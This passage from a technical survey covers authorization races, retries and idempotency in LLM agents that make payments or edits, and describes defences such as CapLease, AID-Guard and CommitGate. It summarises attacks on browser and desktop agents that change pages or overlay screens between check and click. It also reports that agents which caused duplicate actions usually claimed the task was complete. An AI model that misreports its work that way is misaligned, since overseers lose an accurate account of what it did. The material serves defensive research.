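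The researchers built every pair so that its agents would conflict, which is the hardest case for locking and optimistic control. Agents that seldom touch the same records would cause fewer deadlocks and restarts, so CoAgent's advantage would probably be smaller.

### Whether a notice can protect a permission

CoAgent's guarantee assumes that the model judges every notice correctly. In 5 of the 100 trials, the model received a notice but misjudged whether it mattered. That may be tolerable for shared work, where someone can correct a wrong setting later. The same mistake with a permission could lead an agent to make a payment after another agent has already used the permission. A stronger model might make fewer such mistakes, but the models in Santos-Grueiro's tests differed widely in how well they heeded notices. An atomic compare-and-swap refuses the second request whatever the model decides.

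Lyu and colleagues add a safeguard to the notices for actions that nobody can undo, such as payments and outside emails. CoAgent refuses these calls until every earlier-ranked agent has finished, and the model can't override the refusal. This fixes the order of the payments but doesn't ensure that the permission is still unused. Suppose agents 1 and 2 have both read "unused". CoAgent holds back agent 2's payment until agent 1 has paid and finished, and notifies agent 2 that the record has changed. If agent 2 misjudges the notice, it can still make a second payment.

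The payment tool therefore still has to consume the permission atomically. Registering that consumption as an ordinary reversible change would be risky, because CoAgent might undo it while reordering other changes and make the permission usable again. Combining consumption and payment in one irreversible tool would avoid this but cause some delay. Agent 2 might wait so long for agent 1 that an approval valid for fifteen minutes expires.

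CoAgent also tracks only changes made through its registered tools. If a manager withdraws the approval in another system, agent 2 receives no notice, and the payment goes ahead unless the tool checks the approval again.

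## Retries, crashes and lost replies after consumption

Atomically consuming a permission determines which request may act. The action usually happens at an external service, such as a bank, that is outside the permission store's transactions. A crash or a lost reply can therefore leave the store with a record that doesn't match what the bank did.

### Consuming first or acting first

A program can consume the permission before or after it acts, but the choice only exchanges one failure for another:

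| | Consume, then act | Act, then consume |
|---|---|---|
| Record after a crash between the steps | used | unused |
| What the program does on restart if it trusts the record | refuses to pay | pays again |
| Possible failure | no payment | two payments |
| Two simultaneous requests | only one can pay | both can pay |

Consuming a permission before acting is better for actions that must not happen twice, but nobody may notice if the action never happens. Andreakis (2026), in *Machine-Checked Dual-Write Recovery from a Commit Log*, points out that people complain about duplicates, while a skipped event can leave every monitoring dashboard green. A system that consumes first should therefore search regularly for used permissions with no recorded outcome.

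Finding such a permission doesn't show what happened to the payment. Andreakis proved this limit with Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. One example is a service that emails a confirmation for each order and saves its progress after every email. The service could crash just after the mail provider accepts the last email, or before that email is sent. Its database, logs and saved progress are identical in both cases, so any recovery rule that reads only those must make the same choice in both. Resending the email duplicates it in the first case, and skipping it loses it in the second. Saving progress more often can't help, because the service already saves after every email.

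Only a record at the receiving end can settle the question, so recovery depends on what the outside service offers:

| Outside service | Example | What recovery can do |
|---|---|---|
| Gives no information about past requests | a basic web address that accepts notifications | risk a duplicate or risk an omission |
| Lets the sender read what it has accepted | a database table with a full history | send only what is missing |
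| Recognises repeated requests | a payment service that accepts idempotency keys | send the same request again |

The service's history can still mislead a recovering program if an earlier request is in transit. The program finds no payment and sends another request, and then the delayed one arrives. Andreakis also warns that a program with write-only access can't read the history. Security teams like to keep access that narrow, but here the program would have to guess whether the payment went through.

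### One approval, two tokens

A lost reply can also defeat a single-use permission if the system issues permissions as tokens. Suppose a user confirms one transfer of $500. The issuer creates a single-use token, the gateway consumes it and the bank pays, but the reply never reaches the agent. The agent requests the transfer again. Because the first token has been consumed, the issuer creates a second, which the gateway accepts as valid and unused. The bank pays another $500, even though each token was used only once and the requests did not overlap.

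Jinghan Xu and colleagues call this semantic replay in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*. It occurs when one authorization leads to more tokens, admitted requests or effects than its budget allows, even though every token is single-use.

One study gave models from three families 282 high-risk actions and made the outcome of each uncertain in four ways, with three runs of each combination. The agents proposed an equivalent action again in 4,036 of the 10,152 trajectories, or 39.8%. The rate was 58% after a lost acknowledgement, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after a delegation or restart. It varied much less between model families, from 36% to 44%.

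These are rates of repeated requests, not double payments. Repeating a request can be sensible when the first attempt may have failed, and the overall rate depends on the four situations being equally represented. But an issuer that tracked only its tokens granted a new one for every equivalent request, so nothing in the authorization layer prevented those requests from causing a second effect.

### How CapLease identifies and spends an authorization

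CapLease, the system that Xu and colleagues propose, gives each authorization an identity that doesn't depend on a token. The identity has three parts:

- the action, which covers the user, the operation, its complete arguments and the resource it affects
- the confirmation, meaning the particular occasion on which the user approved that action
- the budget *b*, which is the number of times the action may happen

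CapLease stores the agent, session and task separately, as limits on who may use the authorization and where. A sub-agent or a restarted session that asks for the same transfer therefore receives the existing record instead of a new one. If the user wants to pay the supplier another $500, a second confirmation creates a new authorization.

Each permitted use then passes through three states:

1. Issued. A database called the ledger holds a record that allows the transfer. A unique constraint on the action and the confirmation prevents a second record.
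2. Prepared. Before anyone calls the bank, a compare-and-swap changes the state from Issued to Prepared. CapLease also computes an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same across retries, from the record, the number of the use and the tool.
3. Committed. The bank returns a receipt with the same key, and the ledger records that the use is complete.

A user can withdraw the authorization while the use is Issued, but not once it is Prepared. If the bank's reply is lost, the use stays Prepared, and recovery resends the request with the same key. No transition leads back to Issued, so a lost reply never makes the authorization available again.

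The design sets three separate bounds:

effects ≤ admitted requests ≤ issued uses ≤ *b*

The unique constraint limits the number of issued uses, and the compare-and-swap limits admissions. CapLease can't limit effects by itself, because the bank has to recognise the key and refuse to pay twice.

### CapLease against other controls

Xu and colleagues compared CapLease with several other controls on 282 scripted workflows. The table gives the percentage of faulty requests that each control let through:

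| Control | Unauthorized first action | Changed arguments | New token for the same approval | Same token used twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Authority check only | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Consumption control only | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Progent | 11 | 17 | 100 | 100 |
| PACT | 1.4 | 3.2 | 100 | 100 |
| AIRGuard | 1.1 | 2.5 | 100 | 100 |
| SUDP | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Authority check and CapLease | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
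| Server Ledger | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Progent, PACT and AIRGuard decide whether an agent may take an action, so they don't count how often it happens. SUDP is a fairer comparison because it issues single-use grants, each tied to an exact operation. It prevented a grant from being reused but allowed a new grant to be issued for the same approval, which is the fault in the $500 example.

The most useful finding for designers is that the Server Ledger blocked everything, just as CapLease did. CapLease gives the agent a signed document that describes the authorization. The Server Ledger keeps that description on the server and gives the agent only a reference to it, but otherwise uses the same records and transitions. The protection therefore comes from the lasting record, and a company could get it from an ordinary database without adopting a new kind of token.

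The researchers also killed and restarted the software in 12,000 schedules covering twelve points of failure. When the service honoured the key, no authorization became valid again after use and no action happened twice. A service that ignored the key repeated the action whenever it had taken effect but the receipt hadn't arrived. The ledger still limited issue and admission correctly, but that didn't prevent these duplicates.

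CapLease also has to recognise when two differently written calls mean the same thing. In a test with 324 equivalent pairs and 324 pairs with different effects, rules written for each tool reduced the share of equivalent pairs that were missed from 13.9% to 0.9%, without matching any of the pairs with different effects. The rules can't help if the agent changes the action itself. An agent that splits the $500 into two payments of $250 would need a new confirmation, and the person giving it might not know that the original payment had gone through.

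*ACRFence* (2026) proposes using a language model to compare an agent's calls with a log of earlier ones when the agent restarts from a saved checkpoint and repeats them. If the model finds a call equivalent to one in the log, the agent gets the recorded reply and the call doesn't run again. If the recipient or amount differs, the system blocks the call until the agent explicitly starts a new branch. This avoids writing rules for each tool, but preventing a second payment then depends on the model comparing the two calls correctly.

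### What an idempotency key does

An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing beyond the first time. Setting an invoice's status to "paid" is idempotent, but sending $500 isn't. An idempotency key makes a payment behave as if it were, because the service remembers the key and doesn't carry out the same request again. Jena and Dalal (2025), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, drafted a common standard for web services, which expired in April 2026 without becoming final. It recommends these responses:

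| Request | Response |
|---|---|
| New key | process it normally |
| Known key, same content, first request finished | return the earlier result |
| Known key, first request still running | report a conflict (status 409) |
| Known key, different content | reject it (status 422) |

The payment company Stripe works in much the same way. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the older version of its interface saves the first response, including a server error, and returns it for every retry with the same key. Retrying with that key after a server error therefore can't cause a second charge, but it may not reveal whether the first charge succeeded. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* advises treating the outcome as unknown and looking up the payment before trying anything with a new key.

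Stripe may delete idempotency keys after 24 hours in the older version of its API, and it treats a request with a deleted key as new. The newer version has a 30-day window. Andreakis notes that some cloud queues detect duplicates of a message for only five minutes. An agent run that pauses on Friday for someone's approval and resumes on Monday could easily outlast the key of a payment it had already sent. If a payment is still unresolved after 24 hours, Stripe advises against retrying with either the old key or a new one and recommends finding out what happened, through its support staff if necessary.

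The key must also be the same on every attempt. AWS advises developers of long-running workflows to generate it inside a saved step, because code outside such a step runs again after a restart and produces a different key. A key based on a fingerprint of the payment's contents would stay the same, but two legitimate $500 payments to the same supplier would share a key and be treated as one. CapLease avoids both problems by deriving the key from the authorization record and the use's sequence number.

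An idempotency key prevents a retried request from being paid twice, but it doesn't determine whether the request is permitted. If two requests with different keys use the same permission, the bank treats them as separate payments and makes both, so the permission store has to stop the second request.

### No timeout is long enough

An action may still complete after its reply fails to arrive, so giving the permission back after a timeout can allow too many actions. Zhu and Wang show this with a permission for two payments. A coordinator allocates one payment to worker A and one to worker B. B pays. A sends its payment and gets no reply, so the coordinator eventually assumes that A has failed and gives A's allocation to B, which pays again. A's original request then completes, bringing the total to three payments, although each allocation looked reasonable when the coordinator made it.

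A longer timeout doesn't solve this. When the coordinator gives up after a time Δ, the request may have been lost, or it may still be on its way to the bank. The coordinator can't tell which, because it has received nothing in either case. Returning the unit is safe if the request was lost, but allows an extra payment if the request arrives later. Increasing Δ makes late arrivals rarer, but they remain possible unless something guarantees a maximum delay.

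Reversing the extra payment afterwards is no substitute for preventing it. Zhu and Wang point out that the duplicate has still happened, and that the reversal can fail or cost money.

Asking the bank whether a payment exists before resending it can still lead to a duplicate, because the bank has no record of a request that hasn't arrived yet. Li (2026) proved in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that no strategy based only on such checks can guarantee a single effect unless the delay has a known limit. A strategy that would eventually resend a lost request would also resend one that was only late.

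Li then measured how agents handle this in 25,930 runs with nine models and six simulated services, asking the agents to make every action happen exactly once. When the action had taken effect and only the reply was missing, the six strongest models caused a duplicate in 0.5% of runs, because they nearly always checked before retrying. When the request was still on its way, checking before retrying led to duplicates in 56% of runs. The rate was 74% when the network delivered a request twice, a fault that the agent couldn't see.

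For actions without a key, services that offered no way to check had fewer duplicates (13%) than those that did (about 30%). When agents couldn't check, they usually asked a simulated human operator, who always knew the truth. When they could check, they relied on an out-of-date answer. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

For delayed requests, Li also compared waiting with keys. The table shows how often the whole task succeeded without a duplicate:

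| Strategy | Delay always 90 seconds | Delay from 40 seconds to 2 hours | Average task time with the variable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides alone | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 1 minute, then check | 43% | 42% | 2.9 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys accepted everywhere and attached by the harness | 93% | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

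Waiting worked better than keys when the delay was short and fixed, but few real services have a guaranteed maximum delay. The exact figures for the variable delay depend on the distribution Li chose. The remaining duplicates with keys came from agents that had sent the first attempt without a key or had changed the key for the retry. None of the 432 retries that kept the original key caused a duplicate.

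Software that retries without the agent's knowledge can cause duplicate actions. When Li added automatic retries like those in many client libraries, the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The library had already repeated the action before the model received an error.

### Holding the permission until the outcome is certain

If neither the passage of time nor an empty search proves that an action failed, the system has to keep the permission reserved. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) builds a protocol on this rule. The protocol sets aside one use of the permission before the action, as in an ordinary budget reservation, and holds it until the outcome is known. Until then, nobody can obtain a replacement.

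The reservation closes normally when the provider confirms that the action took effect. Otherwise, AID-Guard needs proof that nothing happened, together with a barrier that stops the old request from taking effect later. It can then either release the reservation or transfer it to exactly one new attempt. For this, the provider has to offer four things:

- a fixed identity for the original request, tied to its exact contents
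- a way to end that request for good, so that it either has already taken effect or never can
- a reliable answer about which of the two happened
- a memory of that answer that lasts as long as recovery might need it

Cancelling a retry on the sender's side isn't enough, because the first request may already have gone out. If the provider lacks any of the four, the reservation stays in place until someone establishes the outcome another way.

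Stripe's PaymentIntent, a record of a payment in progress, can meet these conditions. In 30 trials in Stripe's test mode, Tong and colleagues cancelled a PaymentIntent before any money had moved. Stripe rejected a later attempt to confirm it, and a single replacement payment went through. In ten more trials, the software crashed after Stripe had cancelled the payment but before recording this locally. On restart, it blocked any replacement until it had looked up the cancelled payment. Trials with overlapping confirmations and cancellations produced no duplicates either. The email service Resend also passed ten trials, but it stores keys for only 24 hours, after which the protection ends.

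AID-Guard greatly reduced how much work the agents completed. On 48 harmless runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks and attacks, DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 41 without protection and 20 with AID-Guard, a fall of 43.8 percentage points. Qwen3 Max's completed runs fell from 42 to 25, or 35.4 points.

Holding reservations explains few of the failures that AID-Guard added. The test approved only the exact calls in the benchmark's reference solution, each for one use. The two models failed a total of 51 runs under AID-Guard, 13 of which had also failed without it. In 33 of the other 38, the model used an approved tool with arguments that didn't match. Only one failed because the model tried to use an approval twice. The added failures therefore came mainly from very narrow approvals, which a system could loosen while keeping the same rule for uncertain outcomes.

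In a separate set of runs, Tong and colleagues tested approvals that covered a type of call and allowed up to three uses. These raised DeepSeek's completed runs from 12 to 22 of 48 and Qwen's from 17 to 26. None of the 864 attack runs across the different forms of approval led to an unsafe effect. DeepSeek's starting figure was 12 here but 20 earlier under the same kind of approval, so results from these small tests vary considerably.

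The protocol also slowed normal actions, from a median of 2.9 seconds without protection to 6.8 seconds with it. Recovering from a lost reply took 10 seconds on average, and proving that nothing had happened took 14.5. The software was an unoptimised prototype, and most of the extra time for a normal action went on repeatedly checking permissions and saving each step to disk.

### When retrying needs permission too

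The permission can also change while the outcome is unknown. In *Permission to Retry*, Marla and Bhatnagar (2026) start with a refund that a payment service has carried out, but the service's reply is lost. Before a replacement worker resumes the task, the person behind the task loses the right to issue refunds. The worker should not send the refund again, but it still needs to find out whether the first one went through.

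Marla and Bhatnagar tested four recovery policies on this refund task. They combined 14 schedules of crashes, delays and permission changes with three kinds of payment service. One kind recognised repeated keys for a limited time, one only supported queries about past refunds, and one did neither. They ran every combination on both LangGraph and Temporal, which save an agent's progress and resume it after a crash. This produced 336 histories (2 systems × 14 schedules × 3 services × 4 policies), or 42 for each policy on each system. A checker compared every history with a record of actual refunds that the recovering program couldn't access.

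The results were the same on both systems:

| Policy after an interruption | Completed correctly | Rightly refused | Left unknown | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send again with a new key, relying on the old permission check | 15 | 15 | 0 | 12 |
| Check the permission again, then send with a new key | 15 | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Send again with the same key | 16 | 15 | 0 | 11 |
| Look up the first refund and never send again | 21 | 15 | 6 | 0 |

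Checking the permission again prevented new refunds after a withdrawal, but it didn't prevent duplicates while the permission was still valid. Keeping the same key prevented duplicates, except at services that ignored or had forgotten the key, but it didn't stop requests from being sent after the permission had gone. Those late requests count as failures only under the rule that every repeat needs a currently valid permission. CapLease deliberately doesn't apply that rule to a request that has reached Prepared, which may continue after a withdrawal.

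The policy that never resent a request left six of its 42 histories unresolved, and the checker counted them as passes. In three, the service couldn't report the outcome of the first refund. In the other three, the first request was still pending, so a search found no refund, although it later went through. Reporting either success or failure then would have been a guess. The policy kept the reservation in place and recorded the outcome as unknown, which prevented a second refund.

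Two details of the design would be useful in other systems. The permission to look up a refund was separate from the permission to issue one, so a worker who lost the second could still check what had already happened. The software also saved the service's reply before updating its own records. If it crashed after saving the reply, it could finish the task without contacting the service, even when the service couldn't answer queries.

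The study can't show how often these failures occur, because Marla and Bhatnagar wrote the policies, the simulated services and the checker themselves, and no language model took part. LangGraph and Temporal were likely to give identical results, since both ran the same application code. The schedules favour the policy that never resends a request, because they include lost replies and late refunds but no request that is lost on its way to the service. If that happened, this policy would leave the customer without a refund until someone intervened.

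## Checking again before the action and as it takes effect

Checking a permission again just before the action shortens the window in which it can go stale, but doesn't eliminate it. The window closes only if the service that applies the change checks the permission in the same atomic step.

### Shorter gaps between tool calls

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) is the first study of time-of-check to time-of-use races in LLM agents. Lilienthal and Hong took the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, which cover banking, Slack messages, travel and office work, and removed those built to test prompt injection and those that need only one tool call. In 56 of the remaining 66 tasks, one tool call read something, such as a calendar, and a later call relied on it staying the same.

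They tried three defences:

- Prompt rewriting. A model rephrased the user's request to discourage plans that check something and act on it later. This reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53.
- Automatic detection. GPT-4o read the tools' descriptions and marked risky pairs of calls, and a monitor watched for those pairs. It caught 25% of the vulnerable tasks when it examined AgentDojo's reference solutions, and 14% when it examined the agent's own plans.
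- Fused tools. The software combined a risky pair into one tool, so the model no longer had to read the first result before requesting the second call. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap between the two calls from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

With all three in place, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The 12% is puzzling, since 55 of the 66 plans were vulnerable. It may count only the vulnerabilities the monitor detected, because 14% of 55 is about 8 tasks, which is 12% of 66.

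Fusing tools had the largest effect, but it helps only with pairs that the monitor recognises. Lilienthal and Hong call a fused tool atomic, and it is in the sense that the model does nothing between the two steps. But another program can still change the calendar during the remaining 0.07 seconds, unless the tool also uses a lock or a transaction. A fused tool also has to include the logic for any decision that the model would have made after seeing the first result.

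### Validation just before a click

An agent that operates a web browser looks at a page, spends several seconds choosing an action and then clicks. In one test in *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the user wants a plane ticket for at most $600. The page shows $500 when the agent looks at it, but the price rises to $700 before the agent clicks the purchase button.

Jiang and colleagues ran ten open-source agents on 14 cases of this kind, nine on pages they had built and five on live sites such as eBay and Google Sheets. All ten acted on outdated values, such as old prices, and submitted expired codes. Seven also clicked the wrong thing when a pop-up or advertisement took the place of the intended button. The other three avoided this because they select an element of the page instead of a position on the screen. Selecting an element, like using a file descriptor, fixes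 which object the agent acts on, but it doesn't show whether the price is still acceptable.

The researchers then added a check to one of the agents. While the model plans, functions built into the browser record changes to the page's text, structure and layout. Immediately before the click, the software reads that record. If it shows any changes, the software cancels the click and alerts the user; otherwise, the click goes ahead.

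Without this check, the agent made a mistake in at least one of ten runs in all 14 cases. With the check, it made none, and each step took less than 0.05 seconds longer. A warning in the agent's prompt about changing pages made no measurable difference. The tests measured only whether the agent made the mistake, so a check that cancelled every click would have scored just as well. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes, such as a refreshed advertisement, can trigger unnecessary pauses.

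A window of about 0.13 seconds remained between the check and the click, because browsers have no operation that combines the two. To estimate how easily an attacker could hit it, Jiang and colleagues assumed that the planning time is equally likely to take any value between *a* and *b* seconds. The attacker chooses one moment to change the page, and succeeds if that moment falls within the remaining window of *w* seconds. If *w* is shorter than the range of planning times, the attacker's best chance is

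P = *w* / (*b* − *a*)

For a window of 0.13 seconds and planning times that span a 5-second range, from 10 to 15 seconds, this is 0.13/5, or 2.6%. In practice, the researchers succeeded in 2 of 1,000 attempts when they changed the page at a fixed time, and in 3 of 1,000 when they varied the time. But an attacker may be able to try again. If each attempt had an independent 0.2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would be 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%.

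A recheck also detects only changes in what it inspects. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured an average of 6.51 seconds between a desktop agent's screenshot and its next action. Xu's defence took a new screenshot just before the action and compared it and the list of open windows with the earlier state. It caught all 180 attacks that opened a window or brought one to the front. It caught almost none of those that placed a transparent layer over a web page, because the two screenshots looked the same. A check that inspects only the page would also miss a manager's withdrawal of an approval.

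### Accidents and attacks

Shortening the window reduces accidental races roughly in proportion. If competing requests arrive at random, one per minute on average, the chance that one arrives within 1.70 seconds is 2.8%, and the chance within 0.07 seconds is 0.12%. A system that made 10,000 payments a day would go from about 280 collisions a day to about 12, but a company might still not accept a dozen possible double payments a day.

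Such estimates don't apply to requests that arrive together, like the bursts against x402 services. An attacker may also be able to lengthen the window.

### Checking many times

One recheck may make an attack unlikely to succeed, and researchers have tested whether several make it practically impossible. They used the Unix file race described by Bishop and Dilger, in which a user redirects a file name after a privileged program has checked it but before the program opens the file.

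*Fixing Races for Fun and Profit* (Dean and Hu, 2004) begins with a proof that repeated checks can't guarantee that a program opens only a permitted file. The proof assumes that the program can check permission only by file name, that no single call both checks and opens the file, and that the attacker can win every race. The attacker puts a permitted file in place before each check and puts the forbidden one back afterwards. Every check then passes, and every other operation finds the same forbidden file, so the program detects no inconsistency.

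Dean and Hu then dropped the assumption that the attacker wins every race. Their program checks and opens the file once and then repeats both steps *k* times, confirming each time that it has opened the same file as before. That makes 2*k* + 2 calls with 2*k* + 1 gaps between them, and the attacker has to switch files in every gap. If the attacker wins each race independently with probability *p*, the chance of winning them all is about

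P = *p*^(2*k* + 1)

With *p* = 0.1 and *k* = 7, this is 0.1¹⁵, or one in a million billion. The first experiments seemed to support the formula. In a test with races made deliberately easy to win and random delays between calls, 99,992 of 100,000 attacks on a Linux machine succeeded without any repeats. One repeat cut the number of successes to 43,479, and five cut it to 550.

A year later, Borisov, Johnson and colleagues (2005) defeated the scheme in a reply with the same main title, *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*. Their attack gave the program a file name that led through hundreds or thousands of directories. The operating system had to fetch data from the disk to follow it, so the program paused during every call. Unix also records when a program last followed a link, and the attacker watched this record to see when each call had begun. The attacker therefore knew when to switch the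 files and had plenty of time to do it.

The table shows how many of 100 attacks succeeded:

| System | *k* = 7 | *k* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | 92 | 100 |
| Linux | 98 | 22 |
| Solaris | 100 | 83 |

With larger mazes, the attack also succeeded in 83 of 100 trials on Linux at *k* = 1,000. To win 2,001 races in a row that often, an attacker needs an average chance above 99.99% of winning each race. Random delays between the calls didn't prevent the attack. Borisov and colleagues also attacked a version that randomly chose whether to check or open the file in each round, and still won 19 to 88 of 100 trials at *k* = 100.

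The formula is sound, but the races were not independent, and the attacker was likely to win each one. One method of slowing and watching the program worked in every gap, so adding gaps achieved little. Dean and Hu had called independence "obviously not realistic", although they expected random delays to stop an attacker from staying synchronised with the program. Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues point out in *Portably Solving File TOCTTOU Races with Hardness Amplification* that mazes can also lengthen the window in many other file races. Their new defence withstood mazes, so probabilistic checks can work, but only if the probabilities hold against an attacker who tries to change them.

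The same caution applies to the 86% calculated above for browser attacks, because an attacker who could slow down the agent's final step or detect when it was about to click could have a much higher chance per attempt than 0.2%.

Repeating checks is even less useful for payments. Checks that read the same outdated copy of a permission will all give the same wrong answer. Dean and Hu's method also opens the file again with each repeated check, which is acceptable only because opening a file for reading normally has no side effects. An agent can't make a payment eight times to see whether the results agree. If it checks the permission eight times and then pays once, the gap between the last check and the payment is as long as it would have been with a single check.

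Borisov and colleagues instead recommended that the privileged program start a second process, with only the user's rights, to open the file. The operating system then checks those rights as it opens the file, which leaves no gap between the check and the opening.

### Version preconditions

The If-Match header lets web services make a similar check as they write a change. The server labels each version of a record with an ETag, and the client sends back the label it last received. If that label is no longer current, the server refuses the change and the client has to read the record again.

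*OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to actions that may wait a long time for a person's approval. This specification for agent tools has an optional feature called a state witness. When the agent drafts an action, the server takes a small snapshot of the relevant facts, such as the version of an invoice, and computes a hash (a short fingerprint) from it. The server computes the hash again before executing the action, and refuses if the two differ. For the $500 payment, a supplier's cancellation would change the hash, provided that the snapshot included the invoice's status. Either method leaves a gap unless the comparison is atomic with the change.

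Jiang and colleagues propose something similar for browsers. An agent would submit a click together with a condition, such as the button's identity and position, and the browser would carry out the click only if the condition still held.

A version check detects changes only to the record that carries the version label, so the check in the earlier deployment example missed the manager's withdrawal of approval. The service also needs to check that the approval still stands and that it applies to that version.

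### One complete justification

CommitGate, the system that Santos-Grueiro presents in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, requires at least one complete and current justification for the exact change. A justification has up to five parts, which for the $500 payment could be:

| Part | What the service must establish |
|---|---|
| Grant | The manager's approval is still in force and covers this payment |
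| Premises | The invoice is still at the version that the manager approved |
| Dependencies | Any step that had to come first, such as a delivery check, is complete |
| Binding | The payee and amount in the request match those in the approval |
| Eligibility | Nobody has cancelled the task that is making the payment |

Every policy must include the grant and the binding. Whoever writes the policy decides which other parts each action needs. The information may come from several services, so each service signs its own statements, called claims. The agent can say which justification it wants to use, but it can't create or change a claim.

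It isn't enough for every part to be current. Santos-Grueiro gives the example of a ticket, a record in a system for tracking work:

1. The ticket is at version 7, and approval 3 allows a change to it.
2. Someone edits the ticket, which moves it to version 8.
3. Approval 4 allows the change at version 8.
4. The approver withdraws approval 4, but approval 3 is still in force.

| | Approval in force? | Given for the current version? |
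|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | yes | no |
| Approval 4 | no | yes |

A careless service might ask whether there is an approval in force and find approval 3. It might then ask whether there is a claim that names the current version and find the one issued with approval 4. Both answers are true, but no approval in force covers a change to version 8. If *J* stands for a justification and *s* for one of the required parts, the two rules are

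correct: ∃*J* ∀*s*, part *s* of *J* is valid

careless: ∀*s* ∃*J*, part *s* of *J* is valid

The correct rule requires a single justification whose parts are all valid, while a looser rule accepts valid parts from different justifications. CommitGate prevents this mixing by putting the justification's identifier into every claim and rejecting any combination of claims whose identifiers differ. In a constructed test, CommitGate rejected such a combination, while a version without the identifier check allowed the change. Santos-Grueiro found no example of this fault in a deployed product.

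The rule does allow alternative approvals, as long as each is complete on its own. If two managers have each approved the same payment at the current version and one withdraws, the other's approval is enough.

### Validating again inside the write

CommitGate checks a request twice. It first looks through the available justifications and selects one that is complete and current. If there is none, it refuses early and reports whether evidence was missing or out of date. This result is only provisional, because an approval can still lapse before the change takes effect. The service that makes the change therefore validates the authority again inside the write:

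```
J = first complete and current justification       # may still lapse
if there is none:
    return "refused"

begin transaction                                 # takes the lock
    J = first complete and current justification  # look again
    if there is none:
        roll back and return "refused"
    apply the change
commit
```

A withdrawal has to take the same lock. If the withdrawal gets the lock first, the second check detects it and blocks the write. If the write gets the lock first, the withdrawal waits and takes effect after the write. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, a withdrawal that arrived between the check and the write waited until after the write. Without the lock, the withdrawal took effect immediately, but the write still went through.

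Rechecking all the justifications, rather than only the one selected at first, also prevents some unnecessary refusals. If the first has lapsed but another is still complete, the service can use that one to allow a change that is still authorized.

To compare defences, Santos-Grueiro built three test systems, for browser actions, tickets and work divided among several agents. Each system ran the same eight cases under every defence, and half of the cases were unauthorized. The table shows how many unauthorized changes went through:

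| Case | No check | Recheck of the resource | Atomic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority lost before the recheck | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Authority lost after a positive check | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Forged claim | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Required evidence missing | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The second row is the most important for races. The recheck failed every time there because its result, though correct when the check ran, was out of date by the time of the write. All the defences allowed the 12 authorized changes.

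The atomic column covers two defences, CommitGate and a service that made all the same checks inside its own write. They were equally safe, so the protection comes from the atomic check and not from CommitGate's separate selection step. The cases were scripted, and the atomic service and the scoring largely followed the same rules. The results show which faults each defence can stop, but not how often the faults occur.

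### When another service holds the approval

A service can validate an approval inside its own transaction only if it also controls the approval record. If a separate service holds that record, a transaction in the ticket service can't stop a manager from withdrawing the approval during the write. Even if the ticket service checks with the approval service one last time, the manager could withdraw the approval while the answer is on its way back.

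CommitGate uses a reservation to let the ticket service rely on an approval for a short time. The approval service checks that the approval is still in force and issues a signed reservation for the exact change. The reservation includes the ticket's version, an expiry time and a nonce. The ticket service checks all of these details and records the nonce as used in the same transaction as the change, so nobody can use the reservation again or for a different change.

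To test this, Santos-Grueiro had five models prepare a ticket update and then changed the approval while the ticket stayed at version 7:

| Approval | No check | If-Match | Recheck | CommitGate with a reservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remains valid | applied | applied | applied | applied |
| Withdrawn before the recheck | applied | applied | refused | refused |
| Withdrawn after a positive recheck | applied | applied | applied | refused |
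| Replaced by a fresh approval | applied | applied | applied | applied |

The recheck column covers two versions of the recheck, one of them run by the client, and both gave the same results. Within each combination, all 15 runs had the same outcome, as expected, because the models had already prepared their requests and the timing was fixed.

In the third row, the withdrawal came after CommitGate's first check but before the approval service had issued a reservation, so the approval service refused to issue one. If the withdrawal comes after the reservation is issued, the reservation still works until it expires. In a small test with a simulated clock, the approval service issued a reservation at tick 10 that expired at tick 12. The approver withdrew the approval at tick 11, but the ticket service still accepted the reservation at tick 12 and only refused it at tick 13.

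### How long a withdrawn approval can last

Suppose that a reservation lasts for a time τ and that each service's clock is within ε of the true time. The ticket service can then use the reservation no later than

τ + 2ε

after the approval service issued it. The worst case arises when the approval service's clock is fast and the ticket service's clock is slow. If the approval service issues the reservation at true time *t*, its clock may already show *t* + ε, so it sets the expiry at *t* + ε + τ. The ticket service's clock may be ε behind, so it doesn't show that time until the true time is *t* + τ + 2ε.

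If clocks are within 5 milliseconds of the true time, a one-second reservation can remain usable for at most 1 + 2 × 0.005 = 1.01 seconds. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, the clocks on two cloud machines differed by an estimated 0.85 milliseconds at most, so clock error hardly mattered. If each clock could be wrong by 2 seconds, the same reservation might remain usable for 5 seconds.

Once the time limit has passed after a withdrawal, a manager can assume that no outstanding reservation can still be used. The limit applies to when the ticket service accepts the reservation, and the write may finish slightly later. Withdrawals would take effect immediately only if the approval service could cancel reservations or a transaction covered both services.

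For the $500 payment, the bank itself would have to check the reservation, as with a fencing token. If only the company's gateway checks it, the approval can still lapse before the order reaches the bank.

### Delays, conflicts and unnecessary refusals

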